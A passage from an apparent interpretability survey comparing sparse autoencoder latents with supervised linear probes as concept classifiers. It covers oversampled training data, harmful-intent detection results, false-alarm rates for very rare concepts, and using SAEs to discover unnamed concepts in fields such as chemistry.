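Latents trained on synthetic text may respond to its style. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues followed up Anthropic's oversampling test by training classifiers on the latents. Oversampling improved the classifiers on every test set except the one written by people. One influential latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to accompany harmless requests in the synthetic data. Muhamed and colleagues saw a similar effect when training repeatedly on their seed text improved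 results on physics papers but worsened them on physics questions in another format.

### When a probe is enough

Oversampling requires the user to know which concept to look for. A user who knows this and can collect examples can instead train a supervised probe, which takes less compute. The probe is a classifier trained on activation vectors labelled for whether the concept is present. A linear probe on vectors of 8,192 numbers has 8,193 parameters, while an SAE with a million latents has about 16 billion. The probe does not need a latent for the concept, so dictionary size does not matter, although the model must still represent the concept in some usable form.

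Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. They tested whether adding probes built on up to 128 SAE latents to a set of ordinary probes would improve a user's best choice. On average it did not, even with very few examples or when only 5% of examples were positive. SAE width made little difference, even in dictionaries of up to a million latents. Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes did better than SAEs. Their linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

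Bricken and colleagues' results are more favorable to SAEs. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, a classifier using latents from an SAE trained with oversampling scored 0.96, against 0.90 for one using raw activations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On human-written prompts, the classifier using raw activations did slightly better. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

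None of these tests involved a concept nearly as rare as one token in a billion, where false alarms become the main difficulty for both methods. At that rarity, a detector that wrongly fires on one token in 1,000 would raise about a million false alarms for every real mention. Training on enriched text can hide this problem because the concept is common there, so the same error rate looks harmless.

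Probes are less useful when the user can name a topic but not the concepts within it. *Position* recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and an oversampled SAE can do this within a chosen field. Koriagin and colleagues' chemistry latents included one for compound stability and another for the formation of supramolecular structures. Neither required labeled examples. The closest latents in the general SAE were for things like legal protections and protein databases.
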